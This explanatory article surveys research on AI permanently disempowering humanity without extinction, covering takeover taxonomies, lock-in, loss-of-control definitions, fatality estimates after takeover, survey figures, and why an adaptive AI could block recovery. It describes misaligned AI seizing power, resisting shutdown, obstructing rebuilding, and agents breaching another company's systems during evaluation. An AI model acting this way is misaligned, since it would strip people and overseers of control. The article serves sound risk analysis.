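# Permanent human disempowerment by AI without extinction

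## What is permanent disempowerment, and how does it differ from extinction?

Permanent human disempowerment is a future in which people survive but irreversibly lose the ability to steer their civilisation's main decisions and resources. For example, people in a prosperous town some decades from now might have good houses, long lives and no need to work. Every few years they elect a council, which looks after the parks and the school calendar. AI systems run the power stations, the factories and the army, and decide what to build, where the energy goes and which research may go ahead. Some residents dislike this, but even if everyone in every town did, they couldn't change it, because people no longer operate or even understand anything the systems depend on. The arrangement has killed no one, and many residents would call their lives good.

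Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI discuss futures like this alongside human extinction. Extinction is permanent by nature, but a town full of living people could in principle regain control of its affairs, so anyone who calls the loss of control permanent has to explain why the people would never regain it.

### Catastrophes with survivors

The idea that humanity could lose its future without dying out predates the current debate about AI. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called a disaster endurable if those affected could recover, and terminal if it destroyed them or crippled them for good. For example, a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years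 would be horrible but endurable for humanity.

His 2002 paper sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and only the bang is a sudden extinction. In the other three, people could survive without power. One crunch is a world government that uses surveillance to protect itself from revolt and halts progress. The shrieks include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over, and a small group that chooses the goals of the first superintelligence and rules through it. In a whimper, evolutionary competition slowly wears away the things people value.

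*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later replaced these with four classes defined in terms of technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest it could ever achieve.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there.
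- **Flawed realisation:** humanity gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity gets there with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good.

Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw later, and "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the possible value is ever realised. The town would probably count as a flawed realisation, or as stagnation if its AI systems also froze technology. Bostrom points out that the first two classes are purely descriptive, while the last two require a judgement about value. He also uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include AI. Disempowerment and existential catastrophe therefore overlap heavily but are not the same. On that reading, an AI takeover that led to a civilisation full of worthwhile lives would disempower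 people without being an existential catastrophe, because the second concept depends on the value of the future rather than on who controls it.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, according to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Such a catastrophe need not kill anyone. Ord classifies existential catastrophes by the outcome that becomes permanent: a world without people (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia).

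He then divides the dystopias by who wants them, as Formation Research's *What Is Lock-In?* recounts. In an undesired dystopia, people do not want the world they have, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for them to coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants that world and imposes it on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, but they are mistaken because it falls far short of what they could have had.

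### What people lose

Most accounts of how AI could permanently disempower humanity start from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain effectively all power against people's will.

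Much of the writing on AI takeover tries to show that AI systems might gain vast power, but gives little attention to whether people would then lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) separates these two claims and distinguishes two senses of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the ability to do a wide range of things oneself. He uses these to define three forms of disempowerment.

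- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Power-over alone is not enough, since a good basketball coach has it over a team that consents and benefits.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to make a good life for themselves, with food, shelter, friendships and something worth doing.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

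The town's residents have lost almost everything in the third sense and very little in the second. Whether the AI systems dominate them depends on whether unused power counts as domination. Bales thinks the mere ability to coerce people plausibly counts, though he focuses on power that AI systems actually exercise.

He uses these terms to show that "AI systems will gain power" does not imply "people will lose it", because the two claims use different senses of power. Money, technology and energy help with almost any goal, so a capable AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather them. These resources would increase its power-to, which one party can gain without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich while everyone else grows healthier. Domination, however, always has a victim.

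Firmer arguments need more premises. An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Bales argues that this would probably lead to disenfranchisement only if the system had goals that reached far into the future and over a large scale. A program that aims only to give sound advice on one share trade within the next minute would gain little from controlling the world. The argument also requires AI to be in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that their labour is useless to it and their resistance harmless. Outside that zone, people could still lose out as a by-product if AI systems took the resources they live on or reshaped the world for other purposes. Bales concluded that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and in 2024 he called the case for expecting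 such AI speculative.

He says in a footnote that an AI system might pass through the zone, suppress people while it needed them or they could threaten it, and then leave them alone. That would be a takeover and a severe loss of power, but the loss would be temporary because people would regain their influence.

### When the loss is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. In human extinction, no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive, but they never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. In permanent human disempowerment, humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic means of restoring that influence. Under this definition, a large, healthy and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered.

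The second condition excludes many things that people might loosely call disempowerment. A city that lets software control its traffic lights has delegated a decision, as has a finance ministry that lets an AI system draft the budget, but people keep their influence as long as officials or voters can change the instructions, replace the system or take the work back. Dependence is closer to disempowerment, but a country that could not feed itself without automated logistics might still decide what the logistics are for. A temporary loss of influence does not qualify either, though it could be disastrous, as when AI agents seize a country's ministries for a month before engineers shut them down. On this account, people also don't need to supervise every action or understand every component, so long as working institutions let them set objectives and challenge decisions.

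Keeping formal authority does not protect people from disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone, much as a town council could keep meeting after it had lost its influence over the town.

Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish people's current influence from their prospects of keeping or regaining it. *H*, between 0 and 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given moment. *Q* is the probability, once some dangerous AI-driven process has begun, that people keep their influence or eventually regain it. An occupied country whose allies are about to liberate it has an *H* near zero and a high *Q*. A comfortable society that still makes its own decisions, but has just handed its army and laboratories to systems it cannot inspect, may have a high *H* and a low *Q*. Nobody knows how to measure either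 number, and they offer both as shorthand. A low *Q* is also only a forecast. Showing that the loss is permanent requires a reason why people could never regain their influence, and a long period without recovery is not enough to show that.

To show how AI could cause human extinction, one has to explain why nobody would survive, even though people live scattered across the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure. An event could kill billions without causing extinction. Permanent disempowerment requires no deaths, but one has to explain why people would never reorganise. Bostrom asked for the same kind of explanation for permanent collapse, because he expected that people would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a global nuclear war had destroyed it.

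The difference affects how one adds up the risk, too. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *E* the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about. Then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* and *C*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*).

An analyst who imagines a disaster and then asks whether humanity recovers is estimating only the first term. The second term includes a slow slide into powerlessness without any dramatic event. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that omitting the second term amounts to assuming its probability is zero.

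### Two definitions of lock-in

Lock-in is the usual word for the point after which an important feature of the future is very unlikely to change. Ord says key aspects of a civilisation's future are locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote this wording and reject it. They define a feature as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course. Human extinction is one of their examples of lock-in.

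The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose ten people who never age rule the world through loyal AI systems, under a constitution they wrote. They could amend it but don't want to, and given their character, they almost certainly never will. The constitution is not locked in by Ord's wording, because they could easily change it, but it is by the other definition, because hardly any doubt remains about how things will go. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) counts such cases, in which the powerful could change society but won't, among the central ones that the term should cover.

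Ord's reply is that the constitution really is almost impossible to change for the billions of people outside the room. That is true, and it is the difficulty Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had in mind, because "impossible to change" means little until we say for whom. That is even harder to say when some of the powerful are AI systems built to dislike the change.

They admit that their own definition has drawbacks. It treats a group that rashly fixes its first guess about the good society the same as a society that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so. Forethought adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary dependence on past events, and that a locked-in world can still change. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its form of government might change many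 times, yet which country dominated could still affect the very long run.

Each definition is useful for a different part of the subject. Disempowerment is about what people are able to do, so Ord's wording suits it once "for the people who have lost power" is added. His wording fits value lock-in poorly. In value lock-in, everyone with power holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely to adopt others, but everyone may still be able to change course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to keep an institution's goals steady for millions of years. Their definition of value lock-in also doesn't require it to last forever, only that it last at least that long and substantially affect how good the future is.

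### Loss of control

Policy documents more often use the phrase "loss of control", which covers several things. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply it to scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records. The definition now depends on how hard it would be to regain control, rather than on whether anyone can see a way to do it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction and could range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.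 Cases in which humanity survives but cannot regain control amount to permanent disempowerment.

Other official definitions don't require permanence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the STAMP/STPA paper also quotes, defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, similarly defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, was assessing an incident from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped the agents. Under the panel's definition, a loss of control could last only a day,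 which the Safety Report's definition would hardly allow. Apollo Research found existing definitions similarly varied, so it proposed three categories: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

All of these concern control over an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think this is the wrong starting point. Their paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a good harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. Under their definition, loss of control is a matter of degree. It can affect one group but not another, or small goals but not large ones. Enough disruption can also make people lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues believe that AI far below superintelligence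 can already cause such losses.

Two cases show how much these meanings differ. Suppose an AI program spreads across the world's servers, cannot be removed without unacceptable sacrifice, and does little else. This is a loss of control under the definition in Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report, even though people still set and reach their own goals much as before. Now suppose every AI system in an economy obeys its owner, but competition among the owners makes it steadily harder for most people to get what they want. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people are losing control, although no system has escaped its owner's control. The Safety Report's definition excludes this case, as well as that of a dictator whose AI does exactly as he asks. Chin and colleagues' broader definition is the better guide to disempowerment in general, but it doesn't cover whether the loss can be undone,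 so the Safety Report's clause about regaining control is also needed.

### Four routes

Four routes could lead to permanent disempowerment while people survive: a takeover by misaligned AI, a dictatorship that AI keeps in place, a gradual loss of influence that nobody intends, and values that can no longer change. Three of these fit Ord's types of dystopia fairly well. The dictatorship is an enforced dystopia, the gradual loss of influence is an undesired one, and fixed values are a desired one. A takeover resembles an enforced dystopia, except that AI systems impose it instead of a small group of people.

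The dictatorship is a borderline case under some definitions. Bales would not call humanity disenfranchised if a single human despot still shaped civilisation, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how influence must be distributed among people. But if disempowerment means that people at large can no longer steer their civilisation, such a regime disempowers everyone outside the ruling circle. One route can also lead to another. A society that has drifted into dependence has fewer ways to stop a takeover, and a dictator's AI may turn out to be misaligned.

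They differ most in what prevents recovery. In the first two, somebody watches for attempts to undo the arrangement and can act to stop them.

| Route | Who holds power | Does anyone resist correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | AI systems with goals that nobody intended | Yes. The AI systems have reason to stop people from shutting them down or building rivals. |
| AI-backed dictatorship | One person or a small group, with AI as soldiers, police and officials | Yes. The rulers resist, and so do the AI systems loyal to them. |
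| Gradual loss | No single ruler; AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions for competing firms and states | Not as a plan, though each firm or state may resist giving up its own advantage. |
| Fixed values | Possibly people themselves, even most of them | Perhaps nobody has to, because those who could change course do not want to. |

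## Would an AI that took control leave people alive, and how likely is that?

A takeover by misaligned AI would end people's control of their civilisation whether or not it killed them. Researchers disagree widely about how many people it would kill. Some expect it to kill everyone, while others think most people would probably survive.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that if an AI takeover happens, humanity goes extinct in about 25% of cases, and that on average about 50% of the people alive at the time die. Extinction here means that the takeover leaves no human alive within 300 years. He defines death broadly, so that it includes an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent to make them approve of it. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative.

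### Three ways a takeover could kill people

An AI system might kill people to win power or to keep it. This is more likely if the AI is only a little stronger than its opponents, because it has fewer ways to win without mass killing. It might start a pandemic, for instance, whereas a much stronger system could disable every army. Failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit deaths.

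People might also die as a side effect of industrial growth. Once in control, AI systems could build factories, power plants and computers on such a scale that the oceans boiled, or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. They could do this without being hostile to people, just as a construction crew bears no hostility to the soil life it kills when it digs a foundation.

Finally, an AI system might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature prominently in the material AI systems learn from, so a system could come out of training with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because he expects that an AI reflecting on its goals would settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time.

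### Why an AI might spare people

Greenblatt accepts that industrial growth would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. But he thinks a tiny reason could be enough, because the AI would give up very little by sparing people. It would mostly lose resources through delay, since the universe is expanding and some galaxies are moving out of reach for good. Keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use.

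That amount of resources could keep people alive, but in shelters on a ruined planet. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

An AI might keep people alive because it cares slightly about them, or because someone else who cares offers it a trade. For example, aliens it met later might reward it for having spared people. Greenblatt also counts acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Suppose a distant civilisation simulates AI systems that believe they have just conquered their makers, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people just in case. This would only influence an AI that takes such reasoning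 seriously, and Greenblatt says it isn't obvious that one would.

An AI that cared only slightly about people might also fail to save anyone. If it were impatient, it might see a month's delay as a large loss. If several AI systems were racing to expand, one that slowed down to protect people could lose much of its share to the others. An AI might never act on so small a concern, much as companies rarely act on their smallest priorities. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would do little to protect those whose deaths helped it win, because victory would be worth far more to it than that.

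### How the figures combine

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. So the chance that the motive exists and suffices is about

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

He then adjusts this upwards a little, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, which would overcome most of the obstacles, and some chance that it doesn't want to expand quickly at all. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

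An AI that actively wants people dead adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The struggle for power adds about 4 more, since he gives it a 5% chance of killing everyone in the cases where industrial growth does not. The total is 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die from all causes together. Expected deaths are therefore

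0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean a typical takeover kills half of humanity. On Greenblatt's numbers, a takeover is three times as likely to leave survivors as to leave none. His estimate doesn't cover whether those survivors could ever regain control.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance given to an AI caring at least slightly about people. A reader who commented on the notes followed the same reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10–15%, and no experiment supports either estimate. At 15%, the chance that an AI cares slightly and that this is enough to keep people alive drops from 68% to 12%, and industrial growth would then probably kill nearly everyone.

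### The case that nobody survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are the best-known defenders of the view that a takeover would kill everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against the hope that AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he wouldn't give someone $77 just because it is a tiny share of his wealth. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could trade for the sunlight, because the AI could produce more with it than they could, much as horses could still work after the car arrived but no longer earned enough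 to cover the price of their hay.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI wouldn't spare people just because doing so took few resources, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it would have a motive to spare them. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI would have a motive to kill people, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on the essay replied that assigning even several AI guards to watch every living person would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

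The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also replied to Soares, and put the chance that a takeover would kill billions nearer to 50% than to 99%. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on aims such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects the motives of AI systems to be similarly messy. He thinks the most likely cause of human deaths would be fighting between AI systems that each needed to grow fast or seize resources to avoid losing.

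Yudkowsky concedes that an AI would need to care about people only a very small amount to leave them alive. But he argues in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that making an AI care a little is as hard as making it care completely, just as someone has to write all of Windows 11 even if a computer will run it only occasionally. The comparison is convincing if concern for people has to be engineered correctly from the start, but less so if some concern can arise by accident, as Christiano expects.

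Yudkowsky and Soares respond to that too in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website. They suppose that an AI has a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", one among millions, and expect its other preferences to distort it. The AI might edit people to its own taste, as people might edit the parasites out of nature. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or put digitised minds in a simulation where whoever first mastered the environment would rule until the stars died. They offer these scenarios as illustrations and don't expect things to get even that far.

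But in several of their examples, people survive and permanently lose control, so the argument is stronger against a good future than against survival. Part of the gap between the two sides' numbers also comes from different views of what counts as death, so they disagree less than it appears. Soares doesn't count an AI replacing humanity with an improved copy as survival. In the discussion below his essay, he also wrote that he wasn't highly confident in ruling out a small future for people, on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had given the matter little thought because he cared much more about losing the rest of the universe.

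*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats survival without control as a likely outcome if AI development stays on its current path. It argues that even slight goodwill could give people an excellent standard of living, because the AI could share advanced technology while giving up almost nothing. People would miss out on the matter and computing power that the AI kept for itself. Their position would resemble that of residents in a prosperous town who control only local matters, such as the parks and the school calendar.

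### Almost everyone or hardly anyone

According to another reply to Greenblatt's notes, outcomes between a low death toll and extinction are unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Human defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and the death rate jumps. The reply compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, although about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

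On this view, there is a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These probabilities cover every future, including those with no takeover, whereas the figure for expected deaths, about 89%, is conditional on takeover. The figures are consistent if about half of humanity dies in the 8% of cases and every takeover kills more than 1% of people, which would rule out a bloodless takeover: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%. The 29% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25% because it combines extinction with one form of survival without control.

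The argument about resistance depends on people noticing the danger while they can still fight. But in Greenblatt's scenario, the AI holds effectively all power before its factories threaten anyone's life.

### How likely is a takeover?

The chance that AI takes over and leaves people alive but powerless also depends on how likely a takeover is. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by splitting the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and giving each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

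1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity: 40%.
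6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Carlsmith's probabilities for each step multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first five steps alone give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. That figure includes extinction, and he didn't separately estimate the chance that people would be disempowered but survive. These estimates predate ChatGPT, and the first step in particular looks much more likely now.

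A later argument of the same type covers the period to 2100. It has five premises: (1) humanity can build AI capable of permanently disempowering it, (2) someone will build such AI, (3) some of it will be misaligned, (4) some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and (5) it will then succeed. The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so the probability of disempowerment by 2100 is at least the probability that all five are true. The fifth is true almost by definition, because "capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried. Someone who gave the other four 80% each would therefore arrive at a minimum of about 41%. This definition of "capable" also makes the first premise very demanding, because AI with only a good chance of winning would not satisfy it.

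In this argument, too, extinction is a kind of permanent disempowerment, and the most likely kind, because AI with no use for human labour would seem to have no reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt's case for slight concern is a direct reply to that reasoning. Someone could accept all five premises and still expect most people to survive.

### What the surveys count

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. They asked 1,321 participants how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. They asked another 655 the same question with "within the next 100 years" added, and the median was again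 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

A third group of 661 gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Grace and colleagues warn that wording strongly affects such answers, and that AI researchers aren't known to be good at forecasting.

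The researchers answered in autumn 2023, so their views are dated. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, from October 2025, listed the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon". Several other groups have gathered newer estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a nearly identical question from the audience of an event at Harvard, who had chosen to attend and were far more worried than the researchers. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for people who work on existential risk asked attendees a similar question, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Most of this group, too, had already decided that the risk was serious.

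Forecasting panels have tended to ask about deaths instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. In another expert survey, which the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June, a catastrophe could mean deaths, financial losses or the collapse of democracy.

| Who answered | Outcome | Result | Does a peaceful, permanent AI takeover count? |
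|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Yes, if the respondent thinks it severe enough |
| Harvard event audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Mean 50.5% | As above |
| People who work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% | Yes |
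| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow | No |
| AI risk experts, 2026 (University of Queensland) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk if nobody acts to reduce them | Only if democracy and civil rights collapse |

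None of these results shows how likely people are to survive but lose control. The panel counted deaths, so its estimate would leave out a takeover that killed no one. The University of Queensland's experts might have been thinking of a $100 billion cyberattack, which is far less severe than losing control of civilisation.

The joined questions don't separate extinction from disempowerment, so an answer of 5% could mean 5% for extinction and nothing for disempowerment, or the reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that two people both answer 5% and attribute all of it to AI takeover. One who accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would put the chance that people survive without control at 3.75%. One who expects 95% of takeovers to kill everyone would put it at 0.25%, which is fifteen times lower.

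Comments from the February meeting show that this happens in practice. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another said they wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The word "similarly" in the researchers' survey causes the same difficulty, because respondents would disagree about whether life in the comfortable town is as severe as extinction.

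### A better question

An informal online poll at the end of 2025 had separate questions about AI causing mass loss of life and about AI disempowering people without it. The median answer to each was 15%. But only 12 people answered the first question and between five and seven answered the second, so the poll shows little more than that the two outcomes can be asked about separately.

Disempowerment was hard to define in a more careful forecasting exercise, which brought together sceptics and people worried about AI. The organisers wanted to include inescapable dystopias, but couldn't find a satisfactory way to judge whether one had happened. They settled on extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI safety researcher objected that this would capture only about a quarter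 of the catastrophes he expected from AI takeover, since he expected the economy to boom and some people to live. When asked when AI would displace humans, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, but the question also covered a world in which people freely chose to follow AI advisers.

The same researcher suggested a more concrete test of who holds power, which is whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. He would also require that nobody had intended those systems to take over, or that the people who had would regret it. With a test like that, a survey could ask three things in order:

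1. How likely is it that, by 2100, AI systems hold effectively all power against people's will?
2. If they do, how likely is it that at least half of humanity is still alive ten years later?
3. If so, how likely is it that people still have no way to regain control a century after that?

Multiplying the three answers would give the chance of a long loss of control that most people survive. This would be only an upper limit on the chance of a permanent loss of this kind, because people who lost control for a century might still regain it in the next. A survey would need separate versions for dictatorship and for gradual loss of influence, where no AI seizes control.

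## Why is an adversary that adapts harder to recover from than a natural disaster?

A disaster does its damage and stops, whereas a powerful AI could keep working against recovery. This is the usual reason for doubting that people would recover from losing control to AI, although humanity's recovery from plagues, famines, ice ages and wars gives some reason to expect that they would.

### How people recover from disasters

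The researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked how bad a catastrophe would have to be for the collapse of civilisation to cause human extinction within about a generation. If half of humanity died but infrastructure and the climate were unharmed, she thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely. If 90% died and the survivors also faced wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter, she calls it very unlikely. Even if 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people, she thinks it fairly unlikely. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

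Part of her reasoning is that the damage would end. Leftover food and goods would keep many survivors alive for a year or more while they learned to farm and fish. They would need to get through at most a decade of nuclear winter before they could return to traditional farming.

The survivors would also live far apart, in groups whose fates depended little on each other. A drought that starved one group would leave most of the others unharmed. Suppose 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that every group died out would be

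0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez warns that this figure is too low if the groups' fates are linked. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) adds another condition for extinction, which is that people would have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it.

Even if people survived a collapse, small farming communities might need thousands of years to rebuild an industrial society, if they ever did. In a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on the subject, says he thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be unrecoverable.

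Archaeology offers some evidence from smaller setbacks. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions to estimate how populations rose and fell over 30,000 years. It found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years, and fewer than a fifth lasted longer than 500 years. But 86% of the downturns ended with the population still below its earlier level, and a new downturn often interrupted the recovery.

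*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk were as high as 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that it is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. This estimate covers only the kinds of hazard that our ancestors faced, and it leaves out natural disasters that people might survive without ever recovering.

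Extreme global warming would last much longer than a nuclear winter. In a second post, Rodriguez says it could make farming much harder and keep temperatures high for hundreds of thousands of years. She thinks humanity might then stagnate for millennia. But the climate wouldn't adapt to counter people's efforts to recover, such as breeding crops that tolerate the heat.

### An opponent that keeps acting

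AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, contrasts AI takeover with pandemics, environmental disasters and nuclear wars. Most of these would leave part of civilisation alive to recover. After a takeover, however, people would face an opponent that keeps reshaping the world for its own purposes instead of "striking a one-off blow". This explains how a loss of control could become permanent, but the site also claims that an AI which takes control for long-term purposes inherently keeps it permanently. That doesn't follow, because an AI could have every reason to keep control and still lose it.

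Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they replicate and spread, but they lack the intelligence to deliberately obstruct efforts to stop them. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug already in use, for example, but they can't interfere with a laboratory developing the next one.

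An intelligent opponent could remove each of the advantages that survivors have after a disaster. It could do new damage whenever people made progress, and it could cause groups that would otherwise succeed or fail independently to fail together. If there is a 30% chance that the opponent has a method that works against every one of Rodriguez's 800 groups, the chance that they all fail is at least 30%, and adding another 8,000 groups wouldn't lower that minimum.

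Rebuilding also becomes dangerous. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidents, in which AI systems interact in ways nobody intended, from cases in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. An accident stops once people disconnect the systems from each other, just as a stock exchange can halt trading during a crash and reopen later. An adversary may survive being disconnected, wait until people restore the power and networks it depends on, and then undermine their control again. People therefore have to remove the threat before they can safely rebuild, and meanwhile go without the services they shut down. After an earthquake, a city can reconnect its electricity as soon as engineers have repaired the lines.

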